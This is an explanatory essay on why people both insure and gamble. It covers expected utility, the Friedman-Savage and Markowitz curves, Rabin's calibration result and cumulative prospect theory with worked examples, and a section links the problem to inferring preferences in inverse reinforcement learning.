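# Why people both insure and gamble, and what choices can reveal about preferences

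## What is puzzling about buying both insurance and lottery tickets?

Insurance and lotteries both let people pay to change the risks they face. A household that insures its home pays a small, certain premium so that a fire will not ruin the household financially. A household that buys a lottery ticket also pays a small sum, but to take on a risk it did not have before. Many households do both. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage presented this as a puzzle in 1948. Schilirò (2017) recounts in *Economics versus psychology. Risk, uncertainty and the expected utility theory* that there is extensive evidence that people of every income class will buy insurance or lottery tickets.

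The two purchases seem to reflect opposite attitudes to risk, so they are a good test of the much more general practice of inferring what people value from what they choose. Economists do this routinely, and some AI researchers now try to get machines to do it.

### Two purchases at unfair prices

Suppose Ruth's total wealth is $10,000. She faces a 1% chance of losing $5,000 and pays $60 for insurance that would fully cover the loss. She also pays $2 for a lottery ticket with a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000.

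The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Ruth's expected loss without insurance is 1% of $5,000, or $50. The expected prize on her ticket is $1. A price is actuarially fair when it equals the expected payout, and unfair to the buyer when it is higher. Ruth accepts an unfair price both times, paying $10 more than the insurance returns on average and $1 more than the ticket does. Someone who cared only about expected value would turn down both.

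Expected value is not a very good description of how people gamble. *Choice Under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1990) recounts a classic counterexample that Nicholas Bernoulli posed in 1728. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $1 if the first head comes on the first toss, $2 if it comes on the second, $4 on the third, doubling with each further toss. The expected value is infinite, yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently explained this by proposing that a gain of $2,000 need not be worth twice as much to a person as a gain of $1,000. They replaced dollars with utility, a measure of how much a given level of wealth is worth to its owner. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a person with $50,000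 should value the coin game at about $9.

### What the shape of the curve can and cannot do

A utility curve shows how a person's utility rises with wealth. Where the curve is concave, it flattens as it rises, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Where it is convex, it steepens, and each extra dollar adds more. A person whose curve is concave throughout is risk averse, which means she would rather have a gamble's expected value in cash than take the gamble. She would prefer the gamble if her curve were convex throughout.

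It helps to see what three particular curves imply for Ruth, treating each purchase separately and starting from her $10,000.

| How Ruth values money | Most she would pay for the insurance | Most she would pay for the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (every dollar counts the same) | $50 | $1.00 |
| Concave (logarithm of wealth) | about $69 | about $0.95 |
| Convex (utility doubles with every extra $500) | about $7 | about $2.16 |
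| *Price she actually pays* | *$60* | *$2.00* |

The logarithm accounts for the insurance and rules out the ticket. The convex curve, which is admittedly a strange one, does the reverse.

No curve that is concave everywhere or convex everywhere can explain both purchases. If Ruth's curve is concave everywhere, she won't buy the ticket. Buying it would leave her with $9,999 on average, and she likes that gamble no better than a sure $9,999, which is worse than the $10,000 she has if she keeps her $2. If her curve is convex everywhere, she won't buy the insurance. Going without it leaves her with $9,950 on average, and she likes that gamble at least as well as a sure $9,950, which is better than the sure $9,940 she would have after paying the premium.

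This argument rules out one purchase in each case but doesn't guarantee the other, which also depends on how sharply the curve bends. If Ruth's utility were the square root of her wealth, which is concave but bends more gently than the logarithm, she would pay only about $58 for the insurance, so she would decline it at $60. To buy the insurance, she must value the dollars it protects, on average, at least 1.2 times as much as the dollars she spends on the premium. To buy the ticket, she must value the dollars she might win about twice as much as the dollars she pays. An extra dollar must therefore be worth more to her than it is now both at some lower level of wealth and at some higher one. A single curve can have this property only if it bends one way in one stretch and the other way in another, as the curve that Friedman and Savage proposed does.

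Before Friedman and Savage, economists mostly assumed that extra money is worth less and less. *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (Starmer, 2004) quotes their statement that, on this assumption, a person maximising utility "will never participate in a 'fair' game of chance", let alone an unfair one. People plainly do gamble, and Alfred Marshall responded by keeping the assumption and giving up utility maximisation as an explanation of risky choices.

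### Where the numbers come from

What brought expected utility back was a proof. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions of consistency must rank those gambles by expected utility, for some utility function. Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, gives the conditions in their modern form, as four axioms:

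- Completeness: for any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

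The argument depends mostly on independence. The usual defence of it imagines a coin flip in which tails gives Ruth C whatever she chose. Her choice between A and B matters only if the coin lands heads, and she has no evident reason to change her mind about which she prefers. Ruth doesn't have to do any of this arithmetic herself. Friedman and Savage claimed only that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", and asked readers to judge the hypothesis by its predictions.

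Continuity lets us interpret utilities as probabilities. Suppose $5,000 has a utility of 0 and $10,000 a utility of 1. A sum in between has a utility of p if Ruth finds having it for certain exactly as good as a gamble that leaves her with $10,000 with probability p and $5,000 otherwise. Insurance leaves her with $9,940, which has a utility of 0.9913 on the logarithmic curve. Going uninsured gives her a 99% chance of having $10,000 and a 1% chance of having $5,000, so its utility is 0.99, slightly lower than that of insuring.

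The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiply every utility by 100 and add 50, and the comparison becomes 149.13 against 149, with the same winner. In general, replacing a utility function *U* with *aU* + *b*, where *a* is any positive number, turns the expected utility of every gamble into *a* times its old value plus *b*, and the order of the gambles stays as it was. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. Choices therefore fix a utility function only up to its zero and its unit. This ambiguity is harmless because it affects no choice at all, whether among the gambles Ruth has already met or among any she might meet later. An adviser acting on her behalf could use either scale and would never go wrong by it. (Comparing Ruth's numbers with somebody else's is another matter.)

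Changing the shape of Ruth's utility curve can change her choices among gambles. The logarithm and the straight line rank all certain sums the same way, since both assign more utility to more money, but Ruth buys the insurance with the logarithm and not with the straight line. Machina notes that only changes to the utility scale's zero and unit preserve all her preferences among gambles.

### What her choices reveal

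Revealed preference is economists' term for inferring preferences from observed choices. Under its simplest rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a person who chooses X when she could have had Y finds X at least as good as Y. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without any reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far. One objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If Ruth thinks her ticket has a 1-in-100 chance of winning, we learn very little from her purchase about how she feels about a 1-in-1,000 chance.

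There are four main explanations for purchases like hers. The value of an extra dollar may fall over one range of wealth and rise over another (utility curvature). She may know the probabilities but give small ones more weight than their size warrants (probability weighting). She may get something from the ticket or the insurance apart from any money it pays, such as a few days of daydreaming or better sleep (the direct utility of gambling or insuring). Or one of the purchases may be a mistake, perhaps based on a false belief about the odds. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person.

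Each of the four explanations can account for both purchases. Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same behaviour in every situation under consideration, but they may still differ in a new one. Suppose a researcher asks Ruth what certain sum she would value the same as a 50–50 chance of ending up with $5,000 or $10,000, and she answers $7,071. A logarithmic curve fits that answer. So does a straight line, if she treats the half chance of the better outcome as though it were only 41.4%. If the researcher then replaces the $10,000 with $7,071, Ruth should answer about $5,946 under the logarithmic curve, but about $5,858 under the straight line with the same 41.4% weight.

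Questions of this kind are a standard way to measure utility. Machina describes how an analyst can keep halving the intervals until the answers trace out the whole curve. The procedure assumes that the person maximises expected utility. Otherwise, we cannot tell from the answers alone how much of the pattern comes from the curve and how much from the weights.

In economics, something is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, up to differences that everyone agrees don't matter. If we assume expected utility and ask Ruth enough well-chosen questions, we can identify her utility function up to its zero and unit. We can't identify it from her two purchases alone, however many times she repeats them. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) tests for identification by asking whether we would know the answer if we knew everything that data of this kind could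 ever show. Collecting more of the same data can therefore fix a sample that is too small, but not a failure of identification.

Lewbel also insists that identification always needs a model, meaning a set of assumptions about what generates the data. For example, in 1915 Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. The same prices and quantities fit either reading, so an economist could choose between them only by knowing or assuming something about which curve had been moving.

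### The same problem for a machine

In machine learning, the counterpart of utility is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy here means a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the word "planner" for whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including all its rationality and biases. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

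Like the economist, an IRL system that watches Ruth can observe her policy but not her reward function or her planner, so it must assume something about the planner before it can infer anything about the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most work in the field assumes an agent is risk-neutral, which people often are not. If a system assumes that Ruth is risk-neutral, uses the correct odds and values each dollar equally, it can fit her purchases only by adding one reward for holding the ticket and another for being insured. A system that allows for a planner that exaggerates small chances can fit both purchases with a reward function that depends only on dollars.

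Whether the difference matters depends on what the machine is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using IRL to imitate someone, which doesn't require the inferred reward to match her real aims, and using it to understand what she wants, which does. A machine that only has to copy Ruth can buy the insurance and the ticket without knowing why she buys them. But suppose it manages her money, and it could enter her in a new lottery with the same price, odds and prize, telling her about the tickets only if she won. If she buys tickets because she enjoys having one, each ticket she doesn't know about loses her $1 on average without giving her that enjoyment. If she buys them because she gives small chances extra weight, the machine's designers first have to decide whether that weighting is part of what she wants or a mistake in how she pursues it, and they can't tell which from her two purchases.

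## Can the shape of the value people place on money explain both purchases?

A single utility curve can explain both of Ruth's purchases if it is concave below her present wealth and convex above it. Friedman and Savage proposed such a curve in their 1948 paper, *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk*. But the curve also implies that people should welcome some bets that almost everyone refuses, and economists soon began to revise it.

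### A curve with two bends

Friedman and Savage set out to explain five facts. People prefer a larger certain income to a smaller one. People on low incomes buy insurance, they also buy lottery tickets, and many of them buy both. Lotteries usually offer several prizes. The utility curve they drew to fit these facts is concave at low incomes, convex over a middle range and concave again at high incomes.

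Suppose Ruth's present $10,000 is at the end of the first concave stretch of her utility curve. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so we can give $10,000 a utility of 0 and count each dollar of a small change as one unit, which makes losing $60 worth −60. Suppose also that losing $5,000 is worth −6,100 and a net gain of $998 (the $1,000 prize less the $2 she paid) is worth +2,100.

| Ruth's choice | Calculation | Expected utility |
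|---|---|---|
| Go without insurance | 1% × −6,100 | −61 |
| Buy insurance | −60 for certain | −60 |
| Skip the lottery | no change | 0 |
| Buy a ticket | 0.1% × 2,100 + 99.9% × −2 | about +0.1 |

Both purchases pay, though narrowly.

The last concave stretch is there to explain the fifth fact. If the curve kept getting steeper, a lottery organiser could always make a ticket more attractive by doubling the prize and halving the chance of winning it, so we would expect lotteries with one huge prize. Once the curve flattens, doubling the top prize adds less to the ticket's appeal than offering a second prize of the original size.

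Friedman and Savage suggested a social reason for the convex stretch. A little more money moves an unskilled worker up slightly among other unskilled workers, and each further step is worth less to him. Enough money to lift him into the middle class changes his life, so the dollars that get him there are worth more to him than the ones before. He may therefore turn down an even bet that would make him somewhat richer or poorer but leave him in the same class, and still buy a small chance of joining the middle class.

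They expected readers to object that nobody consults "a wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance. They replied with the "as if" defence, which holds that only the accuracy of the predictions counts. Starmer quotes this reply at length.

By that standard, the 1948 paper had not yet shown much, because Friedman and Savage had drawn the curve to fit the facts it explained. They did propose a proper test, which Moscati describes in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Suppose $500 has a utility of 0 and $1,000 a utility of 1, and a person's answer about a gamble between the two implies that $600 has a utility of 0.6. If he is also indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 20% chance of $10,000, with $500 otherwise, then $10,000 has a utility of 5. He must therefore be indifferent between $600 for certain and a 12% chance of $10,000, with $500 otherwise, since 12% of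 5 is 0.6. If he isn't, he does not maximise expected utility.

The statistician Frederick Mosteller and his student Philip Nogee took up the idea at Harvard in 1949, with ten undergraduates and five National Guardsmen. Each subject repeatedly decided whether to risk 5 cents on beating a displayed hand at poker dice, for prizes between 2.5 cents and $5.07. People don't always answer the same question the same way, so Mosteller and Nogee borrowed a method from the psychology of perception and used how often a subject accepted a bet to find the point at which he was indifferent between accepting and refusing. If he was indifferent when he had a one-in-three chance of winning, the prize was worth twice as much to him as the 5 cents he might lose. As Moscati recounts, they concluded that they could measure utility and that their results supported the theory. But the prizes were too small to change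 anyone's social class, so the experiment could not show whether the curve bends where Friedman and Savage said it did.

They tried another defence in 1952, arguing that the axioms behind expected utility are so appealing that people probably avoid flagrant violations of them. Starmer objects that they are inferring what people do from what people accept on reflection, which requires the further premise that people rarely break principles they endorse. That premise is an empirical claim and needs its own evidence.

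### The bets people ought to want

Harry Markowitz pointed out in 1952 that the Friedman–Savage curve predicts odd behaviour. A straight line laid across the top of the curve touches it at two points, one on each side of the convex stretch. If those points are at $8,000 and $48,000, the curve lies below the line everywhere between them. A fair gamble that leaves a person with either $8,000 or $48,000 has an expected utility on the line, so everyone between those amounts would prefer the gamble to keeping what they have.

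Someone with $28,000 should therefore be eager to bet $20,000 on a coin toss. Someone who has $48,000 and faces a 2.5% chance of losing $40,000 should refuse to insure even at the fair price of $1,000. Anyone poorer than $8,000 or richer than $48,000 should turn down every fair bet, including lottery tickets. In practice, people generally avoid large even bets, well-off people buy insurance, and both the poor and the rich gamble.

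Ruth's own numbers have the same problem. If her curve is concave all the way from $10,000 down to $5,000, the first dollars she loses hurt the least. A $1,700 loss is 34% of a $5,000 loss, so it can count for at most 34% of the 6,100 that losing $5,000 counts for, or 2,074. Gaining $998 counts for 2,100. She should therefore accept a coin toss that wins her $998 on heads and loses her $1,700 on tails. It is hard to believe that someone who insures against a 1% risk would do this.

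Suppose we add the requirement that Ruth refuse even an equal toss, $998 either way. Losing $998 must then count for at least 2,100. That leaves at most 4,000 for the remaining $4,002 of a $5,000 loss, so those dollars count for about 1 each, when the first $998 counted for more than 2 each. With these numbers, her curve has to bend a second time below her present wealth. (We could avoid the extra bend by making the $5,000 loss much worse than 6,100, since all we learn from her premium is that it counts for at least 6,000.)

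Markowitz's replacement curve is convex for small gains and concave for large ones, and concave for small losses and convex for large ones. It also falls faster for losses than it rises for gains of the same size, so people refuse even bets. Part of his evidence came from informally asking acquaintances whether they would prefer 10 cents for certain or one chance in ten of a dollar. He gradually raised the sums to a certain $1 million against one chance in ten of $10 million. They tended to gamble when the sums were small and take the certain money when they were large. When he asked the same questions about debts, the pattern reversed.

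He also made the curve measure gains and losses from a person's customary wealth, so the bend in the middle always falls there. Customary wealth is usually what she has now, though it can differ just after a windfall or a sudden loss. *The Birth of Portfolio Theory* (2024) credits him on these grounds with an early contribution to behavioural finance, and prospect theory later used gains and losses too. Because the bend moves with customary wealth, the curve allows both rich and poor people to buy lottery tickets. But wealth alone no longer determines utility. Ruth would value having $11,000 differently from someone who is used to $15,000, and an observer who doesn't know what each is used to can't say where their curves bend.

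Later tests support half of the pattern. *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis* reports that most people behave as Markowitz described when they choose among gains. With losses, people split into groups with different patterns, and the make-up of the groups changes with the level of risk. This is a serious weakness, because insurance is about losses. Even where the pattern holds, it is hard to reconcile with insurance against catastrophe, since a person whose curve is convex for very large losses should rather risk them than insure against them. Markowitz can still explain why people insure their houses, but only if losing a house to fire is too small a loss to reach the convex part of the curve.

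### Why an extra dollar might be worth more

Social class is one possible reason for a convex stretch. In 1965, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested a simpler one, which is that many goods, such as motorbikes, can only be bought whole.

Suppose Sam has $1,000 to spare each month and values each dollar of ordinary spending at 1. A trip to see his family costs $2,000 and is worth 4,000 to him. If he spends his $1,000 on ordinary things, he gets a value of 1,000. If he bets it on a fair coin toss, he has a 50% chance of being able to pay for the trip and otherwise gets nothing, so the bet is worth 2,000 to him on average. He would even accept an unfair bet with a 30% chance of doubling his money, because 30% of 4,000 is 1,200, which is still more than 1,000. Sam bets because the price of the trip makes his utility curve jump at $2,000, not because he likes risk itself.

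In 1980 Martin Bailey, Mancur Olson and Paul Wonnacott replied that someone in this position doesn't need to gamble, because he can save or borrow. If Sam saves his money one month and takes the trip the next, he averages 2,000 a month, the same as with the fair coin toss. With a bookmaker who offers him a 45% chance of doubling his money, he averages only 1,800. Borrowing lets him take the trip sooner and pay afterwards. As long as saving and borrowing are cheap, and he doesn't much mind which month he travels in, they are better ways to concentrate his spending than an unfair bet.

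This reply works well for people with bank accounts, but less well for someone who can't get a loan and whose cash at home might be stolen or is sought by relatives. If Sam had a one-in-four chance of losing his savings before he could use them, the 45% bet would serve him better than saving. Appelbaum and Katz make a similar argument in *Market Constraints as a Rationale for the Friedman-Savage Utility Function*, tracing the concave-convex-concave shape to the constraints people face in markets. A lender who requires borrowers to own a minimum amount of property would have a similar effect, because the last few dollars needed to reach the minimum also give the borrower access to credit.

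If people gamble because they can't save, as these explanations suggest, they should gamble less when saving gets easier. The same is not obviously true of people who gamble out of social ambition. In a study of sports bettors in Kampala, Uganda, published in 2021, Sylvan Herskowitz found that winners put a disproportionate share of their winnings into large, indivisible purchases, and that bettors randomly chosen to receive help with saving showed less demand for betting. The second finding is stronger evidence, because most people who come into a lump of money will probably buy something large with it, whatever made them bet. But someone who bets purely for fun, or because he overrates his chances, has no obvious reason to bet less when he gets a better way to save.

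None of this shows that most gambling has the same cause. Ruth could easily save $2 a week, and in ten years she would have the roughly $1,000 she hopes to win. But it does change what we can infer about a person from a convex stretch. Friedman and Savage's labourer values dollars as he does because of what he wants from life. Sam's curve also depends on the prices and financial services available to him, so it would change if a good bank opened nearby, even if his wants stayed the same.

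### Small risks and enormous aversion

The concave part of the curve explains insurance, but in 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that it can't explain much of the caution people show about small risks.

Many people would turn down a coin toss in which they lose $100 on tails and gain $110 on heads. Rabin showed that if someone would turn it down whatever her wealth, and her curve is concave everywhere, she must also turn down a coin toss in which she could lose $1,000, however much she could win.

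The proof is short if we divide her wealth into blocks of $110:

1. She refuses the bet, so the next $110 is worth no more to her than the last $100 she already has.
2. Dollar for dollar, then, the next $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the last $100. Her curve is concave, so it is also worth at most 10/11 as much as the last $110.
3. She would refuse the bet at any level of wealth, so every $110 block is worth at most 10/11 as much as the block below it.
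4. Call the value of the next block 1. The blocks above her are together worth at most 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² and so on without end, which adds up to 11.
5. The blocks below her are worth at least 1.1, then 1.21, then 1.331. Nine of them, or $990, are worth at least 14.9.

Losing $990 therefore outweighs winning any sum, because the value of each extra dollar falls so fast that even infinite wealth would be worth only a limited amount to the person.

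The most dramatic version of this result does not apply to the Friedman–Savage curve, because the curve turns convex at higher wealth and a big enough prize can still tempt people, but the problem remains in the lower part of the curve. Suppose Ruth's curve below $10,000 has the exponential shape that would make her exactly indifferent to the $100-or-$110 toss at every level of wealth. She would then pay about $720 for the insurance policy that costs her $60. With the numbers in the table, she happily takes the toss, because she counts small changes at face value. If the curve bends gently enough to give a believable price for insuring against a $5,000 loss, it bends far too gently to make people nervous about losing $100.

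The proof's third step compares blocks on one fixed curve, so the proof does not apply to Markowitz's version, in which the curve moves with the person's customary wealth. She can dislike the same small bet at every level of wealth because she is always at the same bend in the curve.

Hypothetical coin tosses may be a poor guide to real purchases, but Justin Sydnor found the same pattern in home insurance, where customers choose a deductible, the part of each claim they pay themselves. In *(Over)insuring Modest Risks* (2010), he showed that most customers chose low deductibles even though the extra cover cost significantly more than its expected value. When he fitted a standard model of risk aversion to their choices, it implied that they were implausibly risk-averse.

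Suppose an insurer offers Ruth a home policy with a $1,000 deductible and will halve the deductible for an extra $60 a year. If she has a 5% chance of making a claim, the extra cover is worth $25 on average. If she has $10,000 and the value she places on money follows a logarithmic curve, she would pay at most about $27 for it. If the curve is instead exponential, and bends just enough for her to pay $60, she would also refuse any coin toss that could lose her $560, however much she could win.

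Buyers of flood insurance behave in much the same way. *Small and Large Stakes Preferences* examines data in which over 94% of households chose one of the two lowest deductibles. Economists often measure the bend of a utility curve by relative risk aversion, which is roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when wealth rises by 1%. A conventional estimate is 1, which corresponds to a logarithmic curve. The flood deductibles imply relative risk aversion above 100, at which a 1% increase in wealth would cut the value of an extra dollar by more than 60%. In the same data, 77% of households bought cover for at least the full cost of replacing their home, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people take their chances with very large losses.

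I think Rabin and Sydnor have securely established that a smooth concave curve over total wealth can't be the main reason why people insure against modest losses. That doesn't by itself justify replacing expected utility with one of its rivals, because *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* proves that arguments like Rabin's also apply to many of the alternatives. We also can't tell from low deductibles alone why people choose them. Customers may overestimate how often they will make a claim, or they may hate having to find $1,000 at short notice.

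### Do fitted curves predict new choices?

About sixty years after the 1948 paper, Daniel Friedman (not Milton) and Shyam Sunder looked at how accurate the predictions from fitted utility curves had been.

*Risky Curves* (2011) sets out a fair test for utility curves. An economist first fits a curve to some of a person's risky choices, then uses it to predict that person's choices in a new setting. The curve is useful only if it predicts better than naive extrapolation from the earlier choices. The book reviews six decades of studies and finds no curve that passed.

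In 1955 the psychologist Ward Edwards fitted curves to the bets of five male undergraduates and predicted their later choices far better than chance. Most of his success came from the curves for how the students treated probabilities. The separate utility curves, which described how they valued money, were close to straight lines.

Studies of farmers were more discouraging. Hans Binswanger asked over 100 men in rural India to choose among eight options, from a certain 50 points to an even chance of 0 or 200, with the average payoff rising along with the risk. The farmers grew more cautious as the stakes rose, as we would expect from a concave curve. But their wealth, schooling, age and caste did not significantly predict how cautious they were. The only significant predictor was luck, measured by how often a farmer had won the higher payoff in earlier rounds. Binswanger's measurements also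 did not predict which farmers would adopt new agricultural techniques, and a similar study in the Philippines found no link between farmers' choices in the games and how much fertiliser they used on their rice.

Measured curves also shift with details that should not affect how much a dollar is worth. Among 178 students at the University of South Carolina, measured risk aversion depended most on whether they faced the high stakes before or after the low ones. In another task, people moved closer to risk neutrality when the experimenters displayed the expected value of each gamble.

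*Estimating Preferences Toward Risk*, however, provides some evidence for utility curves that are not concave throughout. It infers a typical investor's curve from the prices of Dow Jones stocks and of options to buy them. But it finds support for the shapes proposed by Friedman and Savage, by Markowitz and by prospect theory, so it does little to distinguish among them.

The farm studies don't prove that utility curves don't exist, either. Whether a farmer buys fertiliser depends on what he believes it will do and whether he can get credit, so an economist with the correct curve could still predict his decision badly by getting those wrong. Friedman and Sunder propose studying the opportunities open to people, which an outsider may be able to observe. For Sam, that would mean finding out what his trip costs and whether he has a safe place to keep his money. An economist who knew both could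 predict that he would stop betting when the bank opened, while one who had only fitted a convex curve to his past bets would expect him to keep betting.

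## Can the weight people give to small chances explain both purchases?

If Ruth treats a 1% chance of losing $5,000 as a 4% chance, insurance at $60 seems cheap to her. If she treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000 as 14 in 1,000, a $2 ticket seems cheap too. Her utility curve then needs no convex stretch for large gains, and she can still know the true odds. This kind of probability weighting is a central part of prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979.

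### From separate weights to ranked ones

The case for weighting began with choices that no utility curve can explain. *The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) gives an example based on the work of the economist Maurice Allais. Someone might prefer a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000, but also prefer a one-in-a-million chance of $300,000 to a two-in-a-million chance of $100,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that $100,000 has more than half the utility of $300,000, while the second means that it has less than half. The choices make sense if the person sees a large difference between certainty and an even chance, but hardly any between a two-in-a-million chance and a one-in-a-million chance.

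Prospect theory replaced each probability with a decision weight, which was higher than the probability itself for small chances and lower for moderate and large ones. Like Markowitz's curve, it measured outcomes as gains and losses.

The 1979 version weighted each outcome separately, which could lead to implausible predictions when a gamble had several prizes. On the curve that Tversky and Kahneman later estimated, a 0.1% chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.0145 and a 0.05% chance a weight of about 0.0095. Suppose the lottery replaces Ruth's ticket with one that offers a 0.05% chance of $1,000 and a 0.05% chance of $999. The new ticket is worse, but its two prizes have a combined weight of 0.019 instead of 0.0145, so the theory predicts that she will pay more for it. Economists call this a violation of stochastic dominance. Kahneman and Tversky avoided it by assuming that people spot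 and discard obviously worse options before weighing the rest, which most economists found unsatisfactory.

In 1982 the economist John Quiggin proposed a neater solution, now called rank-dependent utility. It applies the weighting curve to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The weight on $1,000 is still 0.0095, because it is the top prize. The chance of winning at least $999 is 0.1%, which has a weight of 0.0145, so $999 itself gets the difference, 0.005. The two weights add up to the weight the single prize had before, so the worse ticket is worth less.

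Rank-dependent utility gives extra weight to small chances only when the outcome is unusually good or bad. Suppose a gamble offers a 40% chance of a large prize and a 0.1% chance of a slightly smaller one. The smaller prize gets a weight of about 0.0005, half its probability.

In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) combined this idea with their own theory, applying it separately to gains and losses. They called the result cumulative prospect theory.

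### Ruth's purchases under the 1992 model

Tversky and Kahneman estimated their formulas from the choices of 25 graduate students. With the median parameters, a gain of *x* dollars has a value of *x*^0.88, and a loss of *x* dollars has a value of −2.25 × *x*^0.88. The 2.25 is loss aversion: losing a sum hurts more than twice as much as gaining it pleases. The weight on a probability *p* is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*c* / (*p*^*c* + (1 − *p*)^*c*)^(1/*c*),

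where *c* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If *c* were 1, every weight would equal its probability.

For the insurance, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Raising the 1% chance of loss to the power 0.69 gives 0.0417. Doing the same to the 99% chance of no loss gives 0.9931.
2. These add up to 1.0348, which becomes 1.0508 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives a weight of about 0.040.
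3. Losing $5,000 has a value of −2.25 × 1,799, or about −4,048. Multiplied by its weight, that makes going uninsured worth about −161.
4. Losing the $60 premium for certain has a value of −2.25 × 36.7, or about −83. Ruth buys the insurance.

The ticket involves both a gain and a loss:

1. Raising the 0.1% chance of winning to the power 0.61 gives 0.0148. Dividing by 1.0234, the bottom half of the formula, gives a weight of about 0.014.
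2. A net gain of $998 has a value of about 436. Multiplied by its weight, it contributes about 6.3.
3. Losing $2 has a value of about −4.1. The 99.9% chance of this has a weight of 0.988, so it contributes about −4.1 as well.
4. The total is about +2.2, against 0 for keeping the $2. Ruth buys the ticket.

Removing the weights, but keeping the rest of the model, shows how much depends on them.

| | Insurance | Ticket |
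|---|---|---|
| Expected payout | $50 | $1.00 |
| *Price she actually pays* | *$60* | *$2.00* |
| Most she would pay with the 1992 weights | about $128 | about $3.26 |
| Most she would pay with the true probabilities | about $27 | about $0.16 |

In this model, Ruth makes both purchases only because of the weight she gives to small chances. The other parts of the model make both purchases less attractive. The value curve is convex for losses, so each of the last dollars of a $5,000 loss hurts less than each of the first $60, and loss aversion makes the price of a ticket painful.

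These weights can also explain why she buys just one ticket. A second ticket in the same draw would double her chance of winning but raise the weight she gives it only from 0.0145 to 0.0218. Two tickets together are worth about 2.0 to her, slightly less than a single ticket.

The experiment supports the general pattern well. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at only $78. For losses, the median student considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 95% chance as bad as losing $84. So students tended to take risks when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and to avoid them when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. Those who were keener on unlikely gains also tended to be keener to avoid unlikely losses, as we would expect if the same overweighting caused both,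 though the correlation was weak.

Tversky and Kahneman paid participants a flat fee and did not play out any of the gambles, but they cite a study by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata that used real stakes. Students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in a single session, and on average they still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value.

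Tversky and Kahneman recommend their formula for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Ruth's chances are much smaller than 5%, so her numbers are less reliable. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people may either greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them altogether. They asked about a few 1% chances, and the median student found a 1% chance of losing $200 as bad as a sure loss of $3, but a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a sure loss of $14. Doubling the loss should not make it nearly five times as bad on a smooth value curve that bends the way theirs does, so these answers don't give a precise estimate of the weight.

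A different formula can fit the middle of the range about as well and still give quite different answers at the end. Prelec derived the weight exp(−(−ln *p*)^*a*) from axioms about choice. With *a* at 0.65, a value he uses for illustration, a 1% chance has a weight of 0.067 and a 0.1% chance 0.030. Ruth would then pay up to $233 for her insurance. Both formulas explain both purchases, so her purchases at $60 and $2 give us no reason to prefer either.

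Weighting also helps explain low deductibles, which a smooth utility curve could not. If Ruth considers the extra cover by itself, a 5% chance of losing $500 has a weight of about 0.11, and the median parameters imply she would pay up to $41 to avoid it. That is well above the $27 the logarithmic curve allows, but still less than $60.

### Disasters that people leave uninsured

The same model implies that people should be most eager to insure against the rarest losses. Each of the following policies has an expected payout of $50.

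| Risk covered | Most Ruth would pay under the 1992 model |
|---|---|
| 25% chance of losing $200 | about $50 |
| 1% chance of losing $5,000 | about $128 |
| 0.1% chance of losing $50,000 | about $219 |

In laboratory studies reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977), people did the reverse, buying more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. The researchers considered two explanations. People's utility curves may be convex for losses, or people may do nothing about a risk whose probability is below some threshold.

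Convexity can't be the full explanation, because on its own it rules out all insurance at unfair prices, including cover for small losses. With a threshold, people can insure against the risks they take seriously and ignore the rest.

A later experiment with 1,730 people tested the models more directly. The researchers measured each person's utility curvature, probability weighting, loss aversion and preference for certainty, then used these measurements to predict 12 insurance choices with 17 standard models, including expected utility and cumulative prospect theory. All the models predicted poorly, often worse than random guesses. People responded to changes in the probability of a loss in the opposite direction from what the models predicted, and they cared less about price than predicted. Their choices were reasonably coherent and correlated with some of the measured attitudes, so careless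 answers alone don't explain the models' failure.

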